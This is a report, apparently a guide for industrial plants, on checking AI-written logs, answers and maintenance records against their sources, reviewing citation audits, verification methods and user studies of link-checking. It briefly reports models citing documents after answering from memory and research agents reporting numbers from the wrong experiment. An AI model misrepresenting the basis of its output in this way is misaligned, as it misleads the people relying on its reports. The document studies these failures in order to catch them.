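Precision and recall soon became standard measures for systems that cite their sources. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to a benchmark in *Enabling large language models to generate text with citations* (Gao and colleagues, 2023).

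Newer audits mostly cover research agents, which search the web many times and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These results show that current systems still make many citation errors on hard questions. The lower DRACO score isn't evidence of a decline, because the two benchmarks score citations differently.

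*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored separately whether a cited page opens, whether it is on the right topic, and whether it agrees with the claim. As the agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell steadily, while the surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A supplier who reports that 99% of an assistant's links open has therefore not shown that the linked pages support the answers. Retrieving twenty pages instead of five also may not make an assistant more accurate.

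Citation scores also depend on the scoring rules. *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for scientific AI agents, uses a language model to judge citations. If a reference has only a title and no quoted text, *AstaBench* instructs the model to count it as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is probably relevant. Under that rule, the drawing of the VHF antenna could count as support for the removal steps. A buyer should ask for the judge's instructions before comparing suppliers' figures.

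None of these audits used maintenance manuals or recordings. An assistant that searches only approved manuals can't cite an unreliable website, but the wrong pages in its collection look much more like the right ones. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, so the published figures can't replace a test on the plant's own documents.

### When the model didn't use the passage it cites

A passage can support an answer even if the model never used it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the capital of Germany. The model might write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that contains the fact. The citation is correct, but it misrepresents where the answer came from. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

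The researchers call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced what the model wrote. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, meaning the model had answered from memory and then found a document to fit. Methods that add links after the model has finished writing can't meet the third condition, because they choose the passage too late to influence the answer.

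This hardly matters to a technician who is checking one torque value. If the link opens the current manual at the right bolts and the manual lists 25 N·m, the technician can use that value regardless of where the model got it, because the technician has read it in the manual, which is the authority.

Whether the model used the page it cites matters more when the page is hard to interpret. Wallat and colleagues are mainly concerned with fields such as law and medicine, where readers may struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports an answer. In maintenance, a diagnosis of an unusual vibration might draw on several pages of a troubleshooting chapter. A technician who can't fully check the reasoning may trust the answer because it cites the right chapter, even if the model wrote it from memory.

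Whether an answer came from the linked page also matters to whoever decides whether to use the assistant. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old torque after a revision changes it. The plant can test for this with an altered copy of the manual, kept well away from the live system. If the copy has 27 N·m where the real manual has 25, and the assistant still answers 25 with a link to the altered page, the number didn't come from that page. A technician who opened the link would notice the conflict, but if the assistant often makes this error, catching it depends too heavily on people opening links.

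### Matching numbers and identifiers

People can't keep opening every link, so software has to do some of the checking. The simplest program takes each number, unit and part number from a statement and looks for it in the linked passage. This is fast and catches changed digits and made-up part numbers. It also catches wrong units if the program compares each number together with its unit, but it can't tell whether the statement applies the number to the right thing.

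Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how serious this weakness is. They used a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems, ran experiments and wrote papers. Because the benchmark includes all the agents' files, people could trace a number in a paper to the experiment that produced it. Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Of these, 211 were results, and 53 of those had no proper support.

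In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported the competing method's score, 0.9992, as the score of its new method. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but 1.57 appeared in the files only as a time in seconds. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

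An agent's files can contain thousands of results, so coincidental matches are more common there than on one page of a manual. But manuals have this problem too, because they repeat the same torque for different bolts.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares words. For each place where the number occurs, it calculates

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the claim)).

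Suppose a statement about a torque of 25 N·m has the words "cover", "bolts" and "torque" around it. A table row with exactly those three words scores 3 / (√3 × √3) = 1. A four-word row that includes "motor", "bolts" and "torque" shares two words with the statement, so it scores 2 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.58.

As a second test, the program repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. To guard against chance matches, the program accepts the claim only if the real number scores better than all the false ones.

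The program accepted 85 of the 211 results, and people judged 78 of those 85 (92%) to be properly supported. But it failed to accept about half of the supported results, so a plant that treated every unaccepted result as an error would raise many false alarms.

The program would need changes before a plant could use it. It ignores whole numbers, so it would skip both "25 N·m" and "breaker 412". Its minimum score is 0.12, which is too low for a torque table. If the manual lists 20 N·m for the cover bolts and 25 N·m for the motor bolts, an instruction to tighten the cover bolts to 25 N·m would match the motor row with a score of 0.58 and pass. Finding the row by its name first and then comparing the number would be safer. The program would then find the row for the cover bolts, compare 25 with 20 and report the conflict.

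### Matching similar text

Exact matching fails when two texts have the same meaning but differ slightly, for example because of a scanning error. Fuzzy matching measures how similar the texts are. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into tables. SCILIRE compares each cell with the paper and shows on a scale how closely they match. On request, it also shows the three paragraphs that match best, with the matching words in bold.

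Scientists in four case studies used SCILIRE for their own work. In the last round of the pilot phase, they still changed 3% to 25% of the values. The researchers don't report how many of those values had a weak match, so the study doesn't show how well the match scores reveal errors.

There is good reason to doubt that they would reveal the worst ones. A common formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both texts. It gives these results:

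| Source | Record | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tighten cover bolts to 25 N·m" | "Tighten cover bolts to 26 N·m" | 97% | Wrong torque |
| "Do not close breaker 412" | "Do close breaker 412" | 91% | Opposite instruction |
| "breaker four one two" | "breaker 412" | 52% | None |

The harmless difference gets by far the lowest score, so no threshold can accept it and still reject the harmful ones. Fuzzy matching is useful for finding the passage, but another program then has to compare the numbers, units and words such as "not" exactly.

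### A second model as judge

A language model can check whether the linked passage supports the statement. This catches errors that matching programs miss. A model can detect that "breaker four one two" and "breaker 412" refer to the same breaker, or that a missing "not" reverses an instruction.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, the same evidence that the human reviewers saw. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of which were real numbers attached to the wrong thing. The word-matching program accepted 7 of the 53.

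The two methods worked best together. The table applies their results on the 129 numbers that nobody had used for tuning to an imagined batch of 1,000 statements, 50 of them unsupported:

| Which check has to accept a statement | Unsupported statements accepted | Statements left for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching program | About 9 | About 476 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 16 | About 65 |
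| Both | About 1 | About 483 |

The best result is based on one mistake among 35 unsupported numbers, so it could easily be worse elsewhere. The researchers also deliberately included many numbers that the program accepts, so in practice people would have more left to check. Even so, letting the model decide alone clearly saves a lot of work and lets more errors through. For job cards that crews will reuse for years, the extra checking is probably worth it.

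The results can also vary greatly depending on which model is the judge. In the original benchmark, GPT-6 Astra judged whether each paper accurately reported the work behind it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Each judge was very consistent when it judged the same paper again, so repeating the test with the same judge would not have revealed the difference. A plant that uses a model as a judge should first compare the model's decisions with people's decisions on the plant's own manuals, and repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model.

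### A second speech recogniser

A control room can check a transcript by running the same recording through another supplier's recogniser and comparing the two texts. This can reveal missing words and made-up phrases without anyone listening to the whole recording, and it is one of the few automatic checks that can find omissions. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, some recognisers left out far more speech than others, so a second one could supply words that the first left out without any sign.

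Running the same recogniser twice is much less useful, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Even two different recognisers don't fail independently. Suppose one gets 2% of breaker numbers wrong and the other 3%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for only

0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%

of the numbers. But noise affects both. If the second recogniser fails on 30% of the numbers that the first gets wrong, both are wrong for 0.6%, ten times as many. Some of those errors will still show up because the two recognisers write different wrong numbers. If the radio cut off the "do not" before the recording began, however, both will write the same dangerous instruction.

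When the audio is poor, the two texts may have so many differences that nobody will read them all. The program should flag differences in numbers, names of equipment and words such as "not", as well as any stretch where only one recogniser found speech. It should ignore differences in spelling and hesitations.

### Asking the model again

When a model's answer is uncertain, asking the same question again may produce a different one. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this at Idaho National Laboratory with an assistant based on GPT-4o. They asked three questions about nuclear power, each worded three ways, and compared the answers by cosine similarity. In its simplest form, this method counts the words in each text and measures how closely the counts agree.

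One question was about the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. The assistant's three answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 °F, and none of the answers mentioned temperature. When the researchers asked what mattered most, the assistant correctly named temperature. It had the information, but a reader could not tell from the agreement between the first three answers that something was missing.

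The similarity scores were also misleading. The answers with 211 and 208 were 95% similar, because only the number differed. The answer with 207 was 63% to 65% similar to the others, mainly because it added advice to consult a data sheet. Lybeck and colleagues warn that "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" get a very high similarity score.

A maintenance assistant should therefore compare the values rather than the whole answers. If it gives 25 N·m three times and 27 N·m twice, a person should check the manual before anyone uses either value. Each question should also start a new conversation. The researchers asked all three versions in one conversation, to imitate ordinary use, and note that earlier answers may have affected later ones.

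Repeating the request and comparing the results catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It misses errors with a stable cause, such as an outdated manual in the collection, because the assistant will retrieve the same wrong page every time. Asking the model to rate its confidence helps even less, since it can give a wrong answer a high rating.

### Comparing the record with independent data

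All the checks so far compare the record with its source or with another AI output. A plant can also compare the record with data from elsewhere, which may reveal a mistake in the source itself. For example, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, built a system that compares what controllers and pilots say with the positions that aircraft broadcast.

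A version of Whisper trained on air traffic speech first transcribes each call. A language model then turns the text into a simple event, such as an instruction for flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120. The system adds the aircraft's movements and checks the sequence against rules from international procedures. The researchers write one of these rules as

G(instruction → F≤30 readback),

which means that after every instruction, the pilot has to repeat it within 30 seconds. Another rule checks that the aircraft then descends. If the pilot of AZA545 repeats the instruction after 8 seconds and the aircraft is descending after 20, the system reports nothing. If a rule is broken, it shows the rule and the observations behind the alert, so a controller can check them.

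The researchers tested the system on three busy hours of traffic at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania. People who had not seen the system's results found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks. The system found 11 of them (a recall of 0.92) and raised about three false alarms (a precision of 0.79). With a smaller, faster language model, it found only 8 of the 12. Twelve violations at one airport are too few to show how well the system would work elsewhere.

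The system also gave the right result in all 1,495 situations that the researchers made by altering real events, for example by removing a readback. This shows that the rules work as intended once the events are correct, but the test doesn't measure errors from speech recognition.

The researchers also reconstructed two accidents from the official reports. In 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 had clearance to taxi to runway 22 in Lexington, Kentucky, but tried to take off from the shorter runway 26, and 49 people died. In the reconstruction, the system detected the error 19 seconds before the impact. A perfect transcript alone could not have revealed this error, because the mistake was where the aircraft went.

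Software at a substation could make similar comparisons, since the control system records when each breaker opens and closes. If the log has an order to close breaker 412 at 14:32 and the breaker is still open five minutes later, the software can flag the entry. The flag doesn't show whether the recogniser made a mistake, the controller misspoke or the technician was delayed, but a person can then play the recording. For maintenance, some electronic torque wrenches record the torque they apply, and software could compare that with the torque specified in the manual.

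This kind of check has two gaps. Luvini and colleagues' system discards calls that it can't interpret or match to an aircraft, so the worst transcripts may go unchecked. A control room should send those to a person. The check also can't catch a false entry after someone has acted on it, because once breaker 412 has been closed, the control system's data will agree with the log.

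## Whether people find errors when they have links

Automatic checks leave doubtful statements to a person, who opens the links and decides whether the sources support them. In experiments, people who use links usually catch more errors than people without them. But many people never open a link, and some trust an answer more just because it has one.

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the habit of relying on an automatic system's output instead of checking for oneself. Links can reduce overreliance by making it quick to check the output, but they can also increase it by giving the impression that somebody has already checked.

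### A test with medical notes

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, report the largest benefit from links. They used the language model GPT-4 to summarise doctors' notes for patients and showed each summary beside the notes. When a reader moved the mouse over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the notes changed colour.

After writing a summary, GPT-4 also made the links by splitting the text into small claims and matching each one to a passage. Doctors reviewed 159 links from 10 sets of notes and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 (11%) involved a slight shift of meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" linked to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. The other 12 (8%) were wrong, mostly because the summary contained unfounded text. Even these experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a summary of about 150 words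 against notes of about 300 words.

Twenty people, most of them members of a university's advisory council of patients and families, completed the experiment over video calls. Each person answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, answering two with links and two without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the person chose all the right options and no others, so a random guess had a 1 in 32 chance of being correct.

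People answered 28 of 40 questions correctly (70%) with links, compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without them. They also took less time per question, 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. In one summary, GPT-4 had written that the doctor wanted extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. The link led to the relevant line, where the doctor had called the patient's hypertension stable, so it exposed the error even though the line did not support the statement.

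The participants also answered questions about summaries that doctors had already corrected. They got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Answering these questions was easier than ordinary checking in one way, because each one drew attention to the part of the summary that was wrong. Someone reading a shift log has no question pointing them to the entry with the wrong pump number. When the participants later read their own medical notes, with no questions to answer, only three followed every link. Two others used links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was right.

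Links in the other direction could help people find omissions. A reader could hold down a key to mark every passage in the notes that the summary linked to. The summary might have left out the unmarked passages. The researchers did not measure whether people found omissions with this feature, although two participants noticed passages in the notes that the summary did not cover. A control room could mark a recording in the same way, so that a checker listens only to the parts that no log entry cites.

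### How often people open links

Links had a much smaller effect when people had to leave the page to follow them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions online, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question came an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers had three links to web pages, some had an explanation, some had both and some had neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

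| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone made people more likely to agree with Theta's right answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Even with links, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

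One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants (61%) never opened a link. Only 45 opened one in all four tasks that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Opening the link may not explain the whole difference, because careful people are probably more likely both to open links and to answer correctly.

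The other 63% opened a link and still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. The experiment doesn't show why, but one likely reason is that the links led to whole web pages. To answer the Brazil question from its links, a reader had to find the country's population on one page and the continent's on another, and then compare them.

Opening links also takes time. People who did so spent 2.1 minutes on a task on average, while those who didn't spent 1.1. To see how this adds up, suppose that one link in 200 reveals an error and that each takes 30 seconds to open and read. A checker then spends

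200 × 30 s = 6,000 s = 100 minutes

for each error found. If the source is already on the screen and a look takes three seconds, the same error costs 10 minutes. Someone who opens link after link and finds nothing wrong has an understandable reason to stop.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, saw even less checking. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five after each answer. Moving the mouse over a citation showed the address of a web page. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (10%). Since they saw only an address, the share of answers that anyone compared with a source was probably lower still.

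People may believe that they check more than they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of those who answered a question about checking AI output, about 75% said they did so at least some of the time. In the experiments, 39% of the people in Kim and colleagues' study and 42% of those given citations in Ding and colleagues' study checked at least once. The comparison is rough, because people in an experiment have little reason to care about the answers, and the survey also counted other ways of checking, such as comparing the answer with other websites. Still, a plant that wants to know how often its staff open links should count this directly rather than rely on a questionnaire.

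A trial should also count how often technicians open sources when nobody is watching. Before their main experiment, which was online, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but a trial in which a supervisor stands behind the technician will probably overestimate how often technicians check.

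### When a link looks like proof

People can take a link as a sign of quality without opening it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73 out of 10. One citation raised this to 8.10 and five raised it to 8.17, so most of the gain came from the first citation.

Some participants unknowingly received random citations, taken from other people's questions. The researchers conclude that even these raised trust, but the effect was small. In their statistical model, a citation added 0.39 points and being random took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about

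0.39 − 0.27 ≈ 0.1 points.

When people checked an answer's random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers with no citation.

People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they checked because they already had doubts or began to doubt because of what they saw. The researchers expected people who discovered a random citation to trust the next answers less, but found no sign of this. A technician who finds one bad link may likewise treat it as a one-off and keep trusting the rest.

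A mark that claims to summarise the evidence can influence people much more than a citation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, showed 81 people short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate and others contained fluent inventions, such as a Chinese dynasty that never existed. People rated each text from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual):

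| What came with the text | Accurate text | Invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Panel showing how many claims had support | 8.08 | 3.93 |

Without any mark, people couldn't tell the accurate texts from the invented ones. The panel, which might read "5/5 claims verified", made a large difference. But the researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always right, and they call the result an upper bound. The result also rests on few texts, and the matcha text was the only invented one that people saw with the panel.

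The researchers also built software to calculate such a score and tested it on 200 AI-written answers, 41 of which another model labelled as containing false content. Given a random pair of one good and one bad answer, the software scored the good one higher only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A version that used only the amount of supporting evidence did slightly worse than chance, at 47%. One reason is that many web pages also support popular misconceptions.

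Nobody in this experiment saw a wrong panel, so it is unclear how many people one would mislead. But people relied heavily on the panel and had no way of knowing whether it was right. An operator who sees a green tick beside "Technician told to close breaker 412" has less reason to play the recording than one who sees only a link. Flagging statements with weak support carries a milder form of this risk, because readers may assume that statements without a flag are correct.

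General warnings are a poor substitute for links. The "Made with AI" banner helped people tell accurate text from invented text much less than the panel did, and one participant said it seemed more like a warning than information. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes but responded better to advice to check the results.

### Passages, explanations or the whole document

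The number of errors people catch also depends on what the link opens. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research organisation CSIRO, gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The participants marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were incorrect. For example, one gave "Alberta, Canada" as the location of a study that took place in Scotland.

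One group could open the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked because they shared the most important words with the answer. A third saw a language model's explanation instead of the article. The researchers left out people who usually didn't open the material, so the results describe what happens after someone opens a link.

The researchers published overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, but showed the share of wrong answers caught only in a graph. It can be estimated from the other two. If people accept a share c of the right answers and reject a share w of the wrong ones, then

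accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second line from the first and solving for w gives

w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the group with three paragraphs, this is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647) / 0.6 ≈ 0.81. The last two columns of the table are estimates of this kind:

| What people could open | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
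|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, and the small differences could be due to chance. But people with explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because most answers were right, so someone who accepted every answer would still score 70%. A supplier that reports only people's overall accuracy with its product may therefore be hiding a serious weakness.

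Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that people usually perform better when a machine gathers information for them, but tend to become complacent and less able to notice its errors when it also recommends a decision. Retrieved paragraphs leave the decision to the reader, whereas an explanation gives the reader a case for one answer.

The explanations in this experiment were especially likely to mislead because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer. When an answer was wrong, the explanation sometimes pointed out the error but often supported it. The participants, however, had read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model with neutral instructions would probably do less harm. Even so, a plant that uses a second model as a judge could use it to select which statements a person checks, and hide its reasoning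 until that person has looked at the source.

People can miss an error even when the explanation contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations had contradictions like this, and 83.3% of the time when the explanations were consistent.

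Short passages may be less useful than a whole article for checking complex answers. In the Australian experiment, all three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as the location of a study. On answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the whole article did better than people with explanations. They also did slightly better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

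A highlighted passage can also draw attention away from an exception nearby. In an invented example, a manual contains these lines:

- "The pump may be restarted after 10 minutes."
- "Record the restart in the pump log."
- "If the motor tripped on high temperature, wait 60 minutes."

Suppose an assistant answers "Wait 10 minutes before restarting" and highlights the first line of the source instructions. The technician sees the same number in both places and stops reading, missing an exception two lines later. If the link had opened the page without highlighting, the technician would have had to search for the number and might have read the exception on the way. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that links could discourage people from reading the whole source.

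The evidence for highlighting the passage on the full page is limited. Kambhamettu and colleagues highlighted passages within the full notes, which worked well, but the notes were only about 300 words long. Irons and colleagues tested the paragraphs and the whole article only separately. Neither experiment shows whether people would read past a highlight in a long procedure.

### Engineers who doubted the AI but kept its text

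Links can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. The participants edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration, and could ask a language model questions about the papers. For one draft, the model's answers had ordinary links to the text of the papers. For the other, the researchers' software split each answer into claims, showed the evidence for each and marked unsupported claims. It also listed claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

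With this more detailed display, average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But people edited the drafts no more than before. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − words changed / words in the longer version,

ignoring very common words. A score of 1 means that someone left the draft as it was. The average was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with the detailed display, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

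This result doesn't show that people missed errors, because it measures only how much they changed the drafts. Correcting one wrong number in a 300-word draft barely changes it, and someone who rewrites the draft for style may leave the wrong number in place. The drafts had no list of known errors, so nobody could count how many errors people found.

The participants' comments suggest why doubt had so little effect. They had about 20 minutes per draft, the system answered slowly, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that the lack of time had led them to rely more on the AI. Another didn't believe everything in the answers but thought they were close enough for the task. The participants also found the detailed display harder to use, and one complained that it was cluttered on a small laptop screen.

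The list of omitted claims is the feature an operational record needs most, but it would have gaps too. In two tests on collections of scientific claims, the software found 62% and 88% of the claims it should have found. If a control room built a similar list from its recordings, the list would also miss any warning that the speech recogniser failed to transcribe.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results seem to conflict on how well people do without links. In the test with medical notes, people who had the full source but no links answered 12.5% of the questions correctly. In the Australian experiment, people who had only the full article caught about 74% of the wrong answers.

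Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Irons and colleagues asked people to judge every answer, so people knew that each one might be wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked questions about a patient's care, and people had to notice for themselves that the summary and the notes disagreed. They also had to choose exactly the right options out of five. The errors differed too, since a patient may not recognise the subtle errors in a medical summary, but anyone who reads an article about Scotland can reject the answer "Alberta, Canada".

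This suggests that, for an operational record, what checkers are asked to do may matter as much as the link. A checker who has to mark each breaker number as right or wrong will probably find more errors than one who reads through the log and signs at the end. No experiment here compared these two tasks directly, so this is an inference from two very different studies.

Links also helped far more in the medical test than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where they raised the share of correct answers only from 21.8% to 31.8% when Theta was wrong. The medical links showed the exact passage on the same screen, while those in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened whole web pages. Participants in the medical test had also just completed a tutorial on the links, and a researcher was on the call.

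In all of these experiments, though, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors. People in the medical test did far worse without links but were about as confident. In the Australian experiment, average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups, including the one that missed most of the wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 even when Theta was wrong, and about two thirds of the people who had links still accepted the error. A checker's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a record is correct.

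### How far this applies to operators and technicians

None of these experiments tested control-room operators or maintenance crews. The NASA engineers come closest, but they were editing drafts about unfamiliar papers, and nobody's safety depended on the result. Conditions for operators and technicians would be better in some ways than in the experiments and worse in others.

Knowing the work should help people find errors. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and Zhang and colleagues excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. An operator who knows that Pump 3 is still tagged out may question an entry that says it is ready, with or without a link. People who know their documents may also use links differently. In the medical test, five people who were comfortable reading their notes began with the notes and used the summary to clarify them.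 A technician who reads the approved procedure first is less exposed to errors in the AI's answer.

Higher stakes should also help people find errors. Irons and colleagues note that their participants had little reason to care about the quality of the data, and that professionals might be less willing to accept a model's explanation. A technician who could be injured by a missing isolation step has a much stronger reason to open the link.

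Time pressure could make people less likely to check the sources. Ha and colleagues noted that some aircraft technicians already start work without reading the whole procedure, and a quick answer with a link beside it could make that more tempting. The NASA engineers changed little in their drafts even with 20 minutes, so a technician with an aircraft due to leave may not open the links at all.

The equipment can also make checking harder. Moving a mouse over a phrase takes almost no effort, but a technician wearing gloves and using a tablet can't do that. Checking a recording takes time even with a good link, because people can't skim audio the way they skim a page. The clip for the breaker entry lasts 15 seconds, so the clips for a shift log with 100 such entries would take 25 minutes to play.

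The experiments probably differ most from a well-run system in how common errors are. In the experiments, 30% or 50% of the answers were wrong, or the questions were only about summaries with errors. In a well-run system, perhaps 2% of statements would be wrong, or 20 in 1,000. If people behaved exactly as they did in the Australian experiment, checkers given three paragraphs would catch about 16 of those 20 errors but also reject about 155 of the 980 correct statements. Checkers given explanations would reject only about 19 correct statements but catch only about 8 errors.

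In daily work, checkers who raise ten false alarms for every real error will soon become less willing to reject anything, and those who have opened hundreds of good links in a row will expect the next one to be good. Ding and colleagues saw no decline in checking over ten questions, but ten questions take minutes, and a technician may use the same assistant for years. People are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than they did in these experiments.

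## A checking procedure, from first trial to sign-off

Checkers become less alert after many links in a row prove correct, so a plant can't rely on people checking only what looks odd. Whoever runs the checking has to decide in advance which statements people always compare with the source, how they compare them, and what result would make the plant stop using the AI system. A manager should work out how much staff time this will take before approving the procedure.

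### Hours per shift

The doctors who validated AI-written summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically took 10 to 25 minutes for about 150 words. As an illustration, suppose a control room produces twelve summaries of that length per shift. At the doctors' pace, checking them all takes between

12 × 10 min = 2 hours and 12 × 25 min = 5 hours.

That is 17% to 42% of one person's 12-hour shift. If an operator can write such a summary by hand in ten minutes, the AI system saves no time. Operators also have to listen to much of their source, whereas the doctors could read theirs. But operators know the equipment and may have heard the calls live, so a trial should measure how long they take rather than use the medical figure.

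A manager who can't spare two hours can have the AI system write fewer summaries, or have people check only the statements that matter most. Asking staff to approve all twelve in twenty minutes means accepting that most of the text will go unchecked.

### A trial that nobody acts on

The safest way to start is to have the AI system write records alongside the ones people already write, while everyone keeps working from the human version. The plant pays for both records for some weeks, but an AI error can't affect the equipment during that time.

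During the trial, reviewers draw a random sample of the AI-written statements and compare each with its source. If a share p of all statements is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without a single error is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If the reviewers find no error in 300 statements, the plant can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At three minutes per statement, checking them takes 15 hours. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the reviewers would need to check about 3,000 statements and find no error, which would take 150 hours.

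An error rate of 1% may still be too high. If the control room works two shifts a day and each shift produces 100 log statements, two statements a day will be wrong on average.

The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but they often come in clusters, for instance when one microphone is faulty. Ten statements from each of 30 shifts, including nights and busy days, are therefore much better evidence than 300 statements from three quiet shifts. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, finding none in the sample shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

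Checking a sample of statements can't reveal omissions. During the trial, people can find possible omissions with little effort by looking for entries in the human log that have no counterpart in the AI-written log. The plant loses this comparison once people stop writing their own log.

The plant should write down its limits for errors and omissions before the trial begins. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to choose limits that the system has already met.

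### What to check every time

Some errors can kill and others hardly matter, so the next step is to sort statements by what could happen if they were wrong. For the 100 log statements of one shift, the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| If the statement is wrong | Examples | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could be hurt or equipment damaged | Switching instructions, isolations, permission to start work | All 30, source first | 60 min |
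| Someone could make a bad decision later | Equipment states, leak rates, completed repairs | All 50, source and statement side by side | 50 min |
| Little would follow | Visitors, deliveries | 2 of 20, chosen at random | 2 min |

The total is just under two hours, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes if people checked all 100 statements as thoroughly as the most important ones. But 18 statements go unchecked. If 2% of those are wrong, about one error gets through every three shifts, which is acceptable only if the statements were sorted correctly.

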